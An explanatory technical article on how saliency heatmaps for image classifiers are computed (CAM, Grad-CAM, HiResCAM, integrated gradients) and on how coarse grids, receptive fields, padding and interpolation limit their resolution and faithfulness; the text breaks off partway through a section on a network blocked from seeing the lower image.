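# Spatial resolution and stability of saliency maps for image models

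## How an image model's heatmap is made

A saliency map is an array of scores, one per location in an input, meant to show how much each location mattered to a model's output. When it is shown in colour over the original picture, usually with red for high scores and blue for low ones, it is called a heatmap. A doctor might get one alongside an automatic reading of a scan, with a red patch over the tissue that supposedly led to the diagnosis. An engineer might use one to find out whether a classifier recognises trucks by the truck or by the road underneath. Heatmaps look precise to the nearest pixel, but often they aren't. The class activation methods described below compute their scores on a small grid inside the model, often 7 cells by 7, and then stretch the grid over the tens of thousands of pixels in the picture.

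### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a number, called the class score, for each category it can recognise. The category with the highest score is the prediction. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods mostly use the raw scores, since the probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" fell.

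Researchers designed most heatmap methods for convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say 3 pixels by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. On a colour image, the filter spans red, green and blue at once, so it has 27 weights, however large the image (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner detects it everywhere. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. A layer has many filters, each producing its own channel, and each filter in the next layer spans all of those channels. Between layers, a function called ReLU typically replaces negative values with zero.

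The grids shrink on the way through. A filter can move two positions at a time instead of one, which halves each side of the grid, and a pooling layer does much the same by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small window. These reductions multiply. The number of input pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells, the stride, doubles with every halving. Here are the sizes for the 50-layer version of ResNet, a widely used family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced:

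| Stage | Grid | Stride (input pixels) | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 1 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 2 | 64 |
| Pooling and first group of layers | 56 × 56 | 4 | 256 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 | 8 | 512 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 | 32 | 2,048 |

Global average pooling then replaces each of the 2,048 final feature maps with its mean. A linear layer computes 1,000 class scores, each a weighted sum of the 2,048 means plus a constant called the bias. The scores don't depend on where values sit within the final feature maps, so shuffling the 49 cells in the same way for every channel would not change them.

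### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that this simple ending makes it easy to trace a score back to places. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last feature maps, $Z$ for the number of cells (49 here), $w^c_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. The class score is

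$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Addition works in any order, so one can sum over the channels first and over the cells afterwards:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Each cell contributes $M_c(i,j)/Z$ to the score, and the contributions add up to the score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues pool by summing instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so in their version the cell values add up to the score.

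Suppose a toy network has a 2×2 grid of cells, two channels and no bias. Channel 1 has the value 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and channel 2 has the value 2 in both bottom cells and 0 elsewhere. Both channels average 1. If the weights for "cat" are 3 and −1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The map has 12 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −2 in each bottom cell. These values add up to 8, so their average is 2, the same as the score.

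This breakdown is exact, but it is by cell of the last feature maps, not by pixel. Zhou and colleagues get a value for each pixel by enlarging the map to the size of the image. They also tested a finer grid. GoogLeNet, another network, ends in a 7 by 7 grid, and they removed its later layers to get one of 14 by 14. They then drew boxes around the marked regions and compared these with boxes that people had drawn. With five guesses allowed per image, the shortened network failed to get both the label and the box right on 43.0 percent of images, down from 49.3 percent for the full network, although it was slightly worse at naming the object. They attribute the better boxes to the finer grid. That is plausible, but the shortened network also had a new convolutional layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid.

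### Grad-CAM

CAM only works on networks that end in pooling and a single linear layer. Other networks need rebuilding and retraining first, and they can lose accuracy in the process. A year later Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score would change if one number inside the network went up slightly. The procedure goes like this:

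1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last, together with the score $y^c$ for the class of interest.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

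4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation, and lay it over the image in colour.

The ResNet in the table has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 gradients. Averaging reduces them to 2,048 weights, the weighted sum leaves 49 scores, and enlargement spreads these over 50,176 pixels. Each score corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its receptive field, the pixels that can influence it, extends well beyond that block.

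CAM and Grad-CAM agree on a network that CAM can handle. The gradient of the score is $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell of channel $k$, so averaging doesn't change it. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map is therefore the class activation map times a constant, which rescaling removes. If the network has further layers after the chosen feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell. Averaging discards those differences, which can cause errors.

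Dropping the negative values also hides evidence against the class. In the toy network the Grad-CAM weights are 3/4 and −1/4, and the weighted sum is 3 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −0.5 in each bottom cell. After the ReLU only the 3 remains, while the score is still 2, so the heatmap omits the evidence against "cat" that counted in the score. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by its results. Without it, their error at locating objects with a single guess rose from 59.7 to 75.0 percent. That is a good reason to use it for finding the cat, but less obviously a good reason when the aim is to show everything that went into the score.

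Rescaling also gives every map that is not blank a bright red peak, so readers can't tell from the colors whether the class score behind it was high or barely above zero.

### Finer maps from pixel gradients

An older approach skips the internal grid altogether. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is nothing like that overall, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels. The pixel-gradient map takes, at each pixel, the largest absolute gradient among the colour values $x_{ijr}$:

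$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network yields a value for each of the 50,176 pixels, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such maps very noisy and hard to interpret beyond a coarse region of interest. Each value measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed by a tiny amount, which isn't the same as how much the pixel contributed to the score.

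Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the gap with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient of the model output $F$ along the way:

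$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, similar to how CAM's scores add up, but at the level of pixels.

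An integrated gradients heatmap depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely helped the model recognise it. Some proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

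### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers, the other main family of image models, use a grid from the first step. A standard one cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then mix information between patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so any map computed from the patch representations has 196 scores to spread over the image. The designer sets this number before training by choosing the patch size. Pixel gradients can also be computed for these models.

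### Fine, stable, faithful

"Accurate" can refer to any of several properties of a heatmap, and a map can have one without the others.

Spatial resolution is the smallest distance at which two sources of importance can be distinguished in a map. It cannot be inferred from the number of pixels in the finished heatmap. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suspected that a 14 by 14 map was too coarse for such thin shapes.

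Stability is the degree to which a map stays the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used. It is the hardest of these to measure because nobody knows the true answer. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the map ranked the patches in the same order. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel-gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The coarse Grad-CAM map was therefore more faithful than the finer guided backpropagation map by this measure, though both correlations were low. Covering patches is an imperfect reference, since a score may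 drop simply because the network was not trained on images with blank squares.

On a photo of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation traces fur and whiskers in crisp detail, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people such maps and asked which of two objects in the photo each map was for. Participants answered correctly 44 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

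Birchfield planted a cue in the training pictures so that there would be a known answer to check the heatmaps against. He trained a network to tell cats from automobiles, with a small white square in the top left corner of every automobile picture. The network came to depend on the square, with an accuracy of 98 percent on test pictures that had it and 63 percent on pictures without it. The Grad-CAM map was coarse but still exposed the cue in this case. Its highest point fell inside the square on every marked picture, compared with 96 percent of them for the pixel-gradient map. For a network trained without the square, neither map ever peaked there.

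A map can also stay the same when one might want it to change. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network called it an airliner with more than 99.99 percent confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still accurately highlighted the animals, which the researchers count as robustness. This isn't stability in the sense above, because the prediction had changed completely. Someone who looked only at those two maps could not have known that the network had misclassified the photo.

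## What one cell of a coarse map covers

Each score in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map covers a 32 by 32 pixel block of the heatmap, and enlarging the map adds no information about the pixels inside that block. The input image is often a reduced copy of a larger one. If a scan 2,240 pixels wide is reduced to the 224 that the network accepts, each cell covers a block 320 pixels wide in the original.

### How interpolation fills the block

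The crudest way to enlarge a map is to give every pixel in a block the score of its cell. The result is a grid of coloured squares, which nobody would mistake for a detailed picture. Heatmap software usually applies bilinear interpolation instead. It places each score at the centre of its block and gives every other pixel a weighted average of the four nearest scores. For a pixel that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from one column of cell centres to the next, and a fraction $b$ of the way from one row to the next, the value is

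$$V = (1-a)(1-b)\,M_{00} + a(1-b)\,M_{01} + (1-a)\,b\,M_{10} + ab\,M_{11}$$

where the four $M$ are the scores of the surrounding cells. If two neighbours in a row score 0.8 and 0.2, and the cells below them score the same, the colour between them changes steadily: 0.65 after 8 pixels, 0.5 after 16, 0.35 after 24. The network computed none of those three numbers. A soft edge like this can look as though importance fades gradually across an object, but any two unequal neighbours produce one.

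The usual tools enlarge the map by interpolation, which makes each heatmap pixel a weighted average of nearby cells. A weighted average can't exceed its largest input, so the heatmap always peaks at the centre of the strongest cell. (If that cell touches the border, the peak is a flat strip running from its centre to the edge.) A 7 by 7 map can therefore peak in only 49 places. If the network relied on one tiny spot and only the cell covering it responded, the peak would miss the spot by about 12 pixels on average, and by up to 22 if the spot was in a corner of the cell's block of pixels. Some newer methods learn the enlargement from data instead.

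### Two objects under one cell

A photo might contain two small birds, each 8 pixels across, with centres 16 pixels apart inside the same block. For simplicity, this example assumes that their contributions to the class score add up and that no other cell responds. In one version of the photo, each bird contributes 2. In another, the left bird contributes 4 and the right one nothing, perhaps because it is blurred. In a third, the right bird contributes 4 and the left one nothing. The cell scores 4 every time, so all three heatmaps show the same round blob, brightest halfway between the birds. A viewer would reasonably conclude that both birds mattered, but that is true only in the first version.

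The network may well encode the bird's position within the block. A cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channel values, and some channels might respond to a bird on the left of the block and others to one on the right. The class activation map adds all of these values into a single number, so it doesn't show which side the bird is on.

Objects in different blocks can also merge. Two neighbouring cells with equal scores produce an unbroken bar, because averaging equal scores gives the same score. Two peaks in one row are separate only if there is a weaker cell between them, so they must be at least 64 pixels apart. (Diagonal neighbours, which are 45 pixels apart, can show a dip between them.) The objects themselves can be closer. If one is at the right edge of its block and the other is at the left edge of the block two to the right, they are 33 pixels apart, but their peaks on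 the heatmap are 64 pixels apart. The map's spatial resolution is therefore roughly one to two strides, even in this favourable case where each cell responds only to its own block.

### Receptive fields, layer by layer

Cells don't respond only to their own blocks. Their receptive fields grow with every layer, and one can compute the width from two running totals. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field so far and $j$ the accumulated stride, both in input pixels. Both start at 1. A layer with a kernel of width $k$ and a stride of $s$ changes them to

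$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j \cdot s$$

The kernel covers $k$ neighbouring cells, which have $k-1$ gaps of $j$ pixels between them, and the field widens by that amount. A 3-wide kernel adds 2 pixels at the start of a network and 32 once the accumulated stride has reached 16. Here is the calculation for VGG-16, an older network whose layers follow one another in a single line:

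| Layers | Kernel width | Stride | $r$ afterwards | $j$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 44 | 8 |
| 3 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 100 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 196 | 16 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 212 | 32 |

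Grad-CAM on this network normally uses the last convolutional layer, where each cell covers a block of the image 16 pixels wide. The cell's value can depend on pixels in a square 196 pixels wide, which has 150 times the area of the block.

Newer networks have larger receptive fields. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, both with a stride of 32. PyTorch's ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 427 pixels because it applies some of its 3-wide kernels just before the stride doubles instead of just after. The difference hardly matters on a 224-pixel image. Even with the smaller field, the cell in the top left corner can draw on everything except the last ten rows and columns, and the central cells can draw on the entire image.

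A network can be designed so that each cell covers an exact, limited area of the image. Yang, An and Xu (2022) did this in *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* with AnchorNet, a small network that picks out promising patches for a larger one to classify. They limited its receptive field to 95 pixels and removed all padding, the rows of zeros that most networks add around the edge of each feature map. Each of its 289 cells corresponds to one 95 by 95 patch, and pixels outside the patch cannot influence the cell through the convolutions. The cells are only 8 pixels apart, but neighbouring patches overlap almost completely, so the small stride does not by itself give the map high resolution.

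### Cells that sit off-centre

The same arithmetic also gives the position of the receptive field, and in some networks this doesn't match the position of the block. Araujo and colleagues derive the centre of the field for cell number $u$, counting cells and pixels from zero:

$$c = -P + u\,S + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the total stride, and $P$ is the left padding summed over all layers and converted to input pixels. For VGG-16, $P$ is 90, so the first cell's receptive field is centred at −90 + 105.5 = 15.5. The cell's block in the enlarged map runs from pixel 0 to pixel 31 and also has its midpoint at 15.5, so enlargement centres the score on the receptive field.

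ResNet-50 shrinks its maps differently, with 3-wide and 7-wide kernels that move two positions at a time over a padded map. When each layer pads by half the kernel width, rounded down, the centres of the cells' receptive fields fall at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. The blocks the heatmap draws for them have midpoints at 15.5, 47.5 and so on up to 207.5. The heatmap therefore shows each cell's evidence about half a block too far down and to the right.

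The shift comes from padding that is used on one side only. On a map with an even number of columns, a 3-wide kernel with a stride of two starts on the zeros at the left but never reaches those on the right. Each time this happens, the centre moves by half a cell of the map being reduced. Over five reductions, this adds up to 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.5 pixels. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, report a shift of 16 pixels for ResNet50, the distance between the middle of the image at pixel 112 and the centre of the middle cell at pixel 96. They found it while comparing the features of ordinary padded images with those of the same images surrounded by real scenery. In the trained network, the two sets of features were visibly displaced from each other, and the researchers had to correct for the shift before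 subtracting one set from the other.

The figure depends on both the network and the size of the input. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, give the general condition. Padding is even if, at every layer that shrinks the map, the input width $h_{i-1}$ and output width $h_i$ satisfy

$$h_{i-1} = s\,(h_i - 1) + k - 2p$$

with $p$ the padding on each side. For ResNets this requires an input width of a multiple of 32 plus one, such as 193, 225 or 257. The standard 224 violates the condition at all five reductions. VGG-16 pools with 2-wide windows and no padding, and for it 224 is fine.

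With a 225-pixel input, the final map has eight cells, with fields centred at 0, 32 and so on up to 224, symmetrical about the middle of the picture. Ordinary enlargement still misaligns the heatmap slightly, because it spreads eight blocks over 225 pixels. Each block is only about 28 pixels wide, so the outermost scores end up about 14 pixels too far in. An enlargement that pins the outer cells to the outer pixels would put every score in the right place.

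All of this concerns the geometric centre of the field, but trained filters can lean to one side. Alsallakh and colleagues found that in ResNets trained on 224-pixel images, some of the average filters next to the shrinking layers were clearly lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels removed most of the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 slightly, from 75.65 to 76.01 percent. Neither team measured how far heatmaps are off in practice, so half a block is only the expected offset for a ResNet at 224 pixels. A user could check it with a planted mark.

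Padding can also change how strongly a cell responds. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic light detector that found a light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, after the scene had moved slightly up or down. When they fed the network a blank image, its feature maps should have been uniform, but they had lines along the borders that grew thicker from layer to layer and spread inwards. In one such band near the top, the detector was biased towards predicting "background", and a clearly visible traffic light there scored 7 percent. Filling the border with mirrored image values instead of zeros made lights in the band detectable again. Retraining with mirrored borders raised average precision, a combined measure of missed lights and false alarms, from 49.6 to 57 percent at the usual overlap threshold.

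The experiment studied detection, not heatmaps, but class activation maps use the same kind of feature maps. So a weak score near the border may partly reflect the cell's location, regardless of the image content there.

### Where the influence concentrates

Most pixels in a ResNet cell's 427-pixel-wide receptive field have little influence on the cell, so it can still carry information about location. Two 3-wide layers in a row, for example, give a field of five pixels. The middle pixel can reach the output along three paths, its neighbours along two each, and the outermost pixels along one each. With more layers, these counts turn into a bell curve. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls the region that has a real influence the effective receptive field. It shows that this region has a Gaussian shape, meaning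 a bell curve in two dimensions, and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field.

The effective receptive field of a cell is still much larger than the block of pixels under it. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) measured it for the last feature map of VGG-16 by computing the gradient with respect to each pixel and averaging over many images. A Gaussian with standard deviations of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically fitted the result almost perfectly. The blocks in that map are 16 pixels wide. If influence follows the fitted curve, only about 4 percent of it comes from the block under the cell, and a square must be roughly eight blocks wide to capture 90 percent.

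Kim and colleagues argue that bilinear interpolation is therefore the wrong way to enlarge a class activation map. They propose Gaussian upsampling, in which each cell spreads its score over the picture in the shape of its effective receptive field:

$$L_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}-\frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

where $(x_i, y_j)$ is the position of the cell in the picture. The difference is large. With bilinear interpolation, the colour from a single active cell in a 14 by 14 map fades to nothing 16 pixels from its centre. With the Gaussian it is still at 88 percent there, and at 61 percent after 32 pixels. Two equally strong cells up to about 64 pixels apart blend into one hump, whereas bilinear interpolation can separate them at 32. The Gaussian map looks blurrier, but the blur corresponds to something in the network.

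To test the idea, they kept the highest-scoring half of each picture, blanked out the rest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A smaller drop suggests that the map had found the important regions. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. Their own method, Extended-CAM, does not average gradients over cells.

| Method | Average drop, bilinear (%) | Average drop, Gaussian (%) |
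|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| Extended-CAM | 79.2 | 39.9 |

Gaussian upsampling helped Grad-CAM a little, made Grad-CAM++ slightly worse and greatly improved Extended-CAM. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the total amount of smoothing. Averaging the gradients already smooths the map, so Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ get smoothed twice. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence for the Gaussian shape in particular. A smooth map also leaves large connected pieces of the picture visible, and a classifier may perform better on those than on scattered fragments.

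### Tracing a cell back to its pixels

An average over many images can hide a lot of variation between individual cells. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked at cells one at a time, asking which pixels would have to change for a given cell to go silent. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run an image through the network and choose one cell of the last feature map.
2. Add up the absolute values of all channels at that cell.
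3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every pixel, divide by the largest absolute gradient, and move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.
4. Repeat this 500 times.
5. Take the absolute difference between the altered image and the original, blur it slightly and rescale it.

For a photo of a bear and the network ResNet101, some cells depended on a compact part of the bear, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background around it. The resulting pictures extended beyond the cells' own blocks, so the cells did not depend only on the pixels beneath them.

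Zhang and Günther then compared three face-recognition networks of different depths on a photo of a face in profile. In the shallowest, each cell corresponded to a fairly fixed local region. In the two deeper ones, IResNet50 and IResNet101, the regions were larger and had shifted, so cells in the top row of the map depended on the centre of the face instead of the area they overlay. A heatmap enlarged from such a map would be misplaced as well as blurred, colouring the forehead for evidence that came from the nose.

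They conclude that class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is pictures for a handful of images, with no measurement of how far the regions lie from their cells or how often they stray. The pictures could also be read differently, because the procedure finds the pixels that most effectively silence a cell, which need not be the ones that activated it. And because each picture is rescaled to its own maximum, a cell with very little activation looks as vivid as a strongly active one, which could matter for the top row of a portrait. Drift of this kind would still not be surprising, since a ResNet classifier averages over all cells before computing its scores, and nothing in its training favors cells that represent the pixels directly below them.

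The paper does report numbers for a related use of the method, which produces a heatmap for the class score instead of for a single cell. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, removing the top tenth of pixels by this heatmap damaged the predictions more than removing Grad-CAM's top tenth (0.43 against 0.27, on a score that rises with the damage). Removing the top half did slightly less damage with this heatmap than with Grad-CAM (2.17 against 2.26). Grad-CAM's coarse map was thus about as good at finding the most important half of the pixels but clearly worse at finding the most important tenth, as one would expect if its scores are roughly but not exactly in place.

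### Local detail in wide receptive fields

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) found, however, that features with large receptive fields retain fine location information to a surprising degree. The last of the network's five convolutional layers had a receptive field of 163 pixels and a stride of 16.

One experiment cut a photo into 16 by 16 patches and replaced each with patches from other photos whose cells had similar features. Each cell's field covered a large part of the photo, but the replacements matched what was at the field's centre, with cats' eyes replacing eyes and wheels replacing wheels. Another experiment trained simple classifiers to name the body part or object part at a marked point. Features from the fourth layer gave 56 percent accuracy, against 51 percent for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of the edges around a point.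 Two of these classifiers, for a cat's left eye and its nose, were then moved across the image one pixel at a time. The strongest response often fell within a few pixels of the right spot, which is less than the 16 pixels between cells.

These results indicate that, in a network of this depth, a cell's features mostly describe what lies near the centre of its receptive field rather than summarising the whole field evenly, so it is reasonable to draw the cell's score there. They don't show that heatmaps are fine-grained. The classifiers used all of a cell's channel values (256 in the fifth layer), whereas a class activation map has only one weighted sum per cell. Long and colleagues also had to compute responses at single-pixel steps to get resolution finer than the stride, while an ordinary heatmap has one sample per stride. When they predicted the positions of eyes and noses from the normal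 grid, they noticed small offsets, which they attributed to the stride.

A five-layer network is also closer in depth to the shallow face-recognition network, whose cells stayed in place, than to ResNet101. Even a cell that describes its own centre well can depend on distant pixels.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

One can test how much distant pixels can matter by changing them and leaving the marked region alone. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, for networks that explain their predictions by comparison. ProtoPNet, the best known, learns a set of prototypes, such as the wing of a particular bird in a training photo. For a new picture, it compares every cell of its last feature map with each prototype, enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the picture,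 and draws a box around the 10 percent of pixels with the highest similarity. The user is supposed to read the box as "this part of the bird looks like that one".

Sacha and colleagues took the most active prototype for each test picture and searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken it. If the similarity depended only on what was inside the box, no such change could have any effect. They measured the shift of the box as one minus the overlap between its old and new positions, where overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. The bird results are for 200 species, and the underlying network is a ResNet-34 unless the table says otherwise:

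| Network | Shift of the box (%) | Drop in similarity (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet on VGG16, birds | 17.9 | 7.0 | 71.0 → 64.9 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 35.3 | 28.4 | 88.1 → 78.1 |
| TesNet, birds | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 → 75.8 |

On the bird photos, the similarity score of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter, although the part of the picture that supposedly matched was unchanged. The drop was smaller with VGG16, a difference that Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field. TesNet, a related network that measures similarity differently, was even more robust.

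These numbers describe a worst case, because the changes came from a search designed to do harm. Natural backgrounds will rarely have as large an effect. The benchmark also covers only prototype networks. But stretching a class activation map's grid of cells over the image relies on the same assumption, so these maps presumably have the same weakness on the same kind of backbone.

Training can reduce this weakness without changing the architecture. Sacha and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet with random rectangles of the pictures greyed out or covered in noise, and with a penalty whenever hiding everything outside the marked region changed the similarities. On the bird photos, the shift of the box fell from 24.0 to 8.5 percent and the drop in similarity from 23.7 to 1.7 percent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 76 percent. The theoretical receptive field stayed the same size,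 but the network had learned to make less use of the field's outer parts.

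## How a map can mark places the model did not use

Even if every cell depended only on the pixels beneath it, a Grad-CAM heatmap could still highlight cells the model did not use. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients over all cells, but the layers that follow may use the same channel differently in different parts of the image.

### One weight for a whole channel

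Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all cells, so it can highlight a cell where more activation lowers the class score. For example, a channel might have two cells, with activations of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and class-score gradients of 2 and −1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, and returns (0.5, 1.5), so the heatmap peaks at the right cell even though the gradient there is negative. If a single linear layer computes the score, the right cell contributes 3 × (−1) = −3.

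Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, HiResCAM returns (2, −3). With a single linear layer, these values add up to −1, the class score without its bias. The ReLU removes the negative value, leaving only the left cell. Grad-CAM's two values add up to 2, a number the network never computed.

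HiResCAM is short for "High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping". The method keeps the detail in the gradients, but its map has exactly as many cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer.

### Where HiResCAM's guarantee holds

In a network that ends in one fully connected layer, every cell of every channel has its own weight. The gradient of the score at a cell is that weight, so $H^c_{ij}$ is the amount that the cell adds to the score. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that HiResCAM, when applied to the last convolutional layer, marks exactly the cells that raise the score.

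ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map before their one fully connected layer. In these networks, averaging the gradients at the last convolutional layer does not change the heatmap, so Grad-CAM gives the same result as HiResCAM and CAM.

| Network and layer | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide? | Does HiResCAM's guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one fully connected layer; last convolutional layer | Yes | Yes |
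| One fully connected layer without pooling; last convolutional layer | Generally not | Yes |
| Several fully connected layers, or a map from an earlier layer | Generally not | No |

VGG-16 belongs in the bottom row because it has three fully connected layers. In such a network, the gradient only describes how the score responds to small changes, so a cell with zero gradient can still have contributed to the score. The guarantee also covers only the cells, not the pixels under them, because the receptive fields are wide.

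To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet, with each pair comparing Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the same photo and class. For dogs, workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71 percent of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14 percent. For most classes, they also found Grad-CAM more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of the objects, averaging 31.8 percent against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM.

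So the map that misrepresents the calculation looked better to people and scored better on overlap. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging tends to expand the marked area, which helps the map cover an object when the model used only part of it. They argue that overlap with the object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. For example, if a model recognises boats by the water, the heatmap should mark the water.

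In one set of examples, a network predicted lung abnormalities from chest CT scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the model used the wrong part of the body and rejected it.

The two methods don't always produce visibly different maps. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies malicious programs by turning them into images, compares the methods on two samples and finds almost identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer.

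### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which highlighting in some places is certain to be wrong. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which leaves final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and trained the network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed the weights for the lower nine rows of cells at zero, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

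Those five rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. The bottom 54 rows, 24 percent of the image, cannot influence the output. The network was still a reasonable classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5 percent of the validation photos, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the block.

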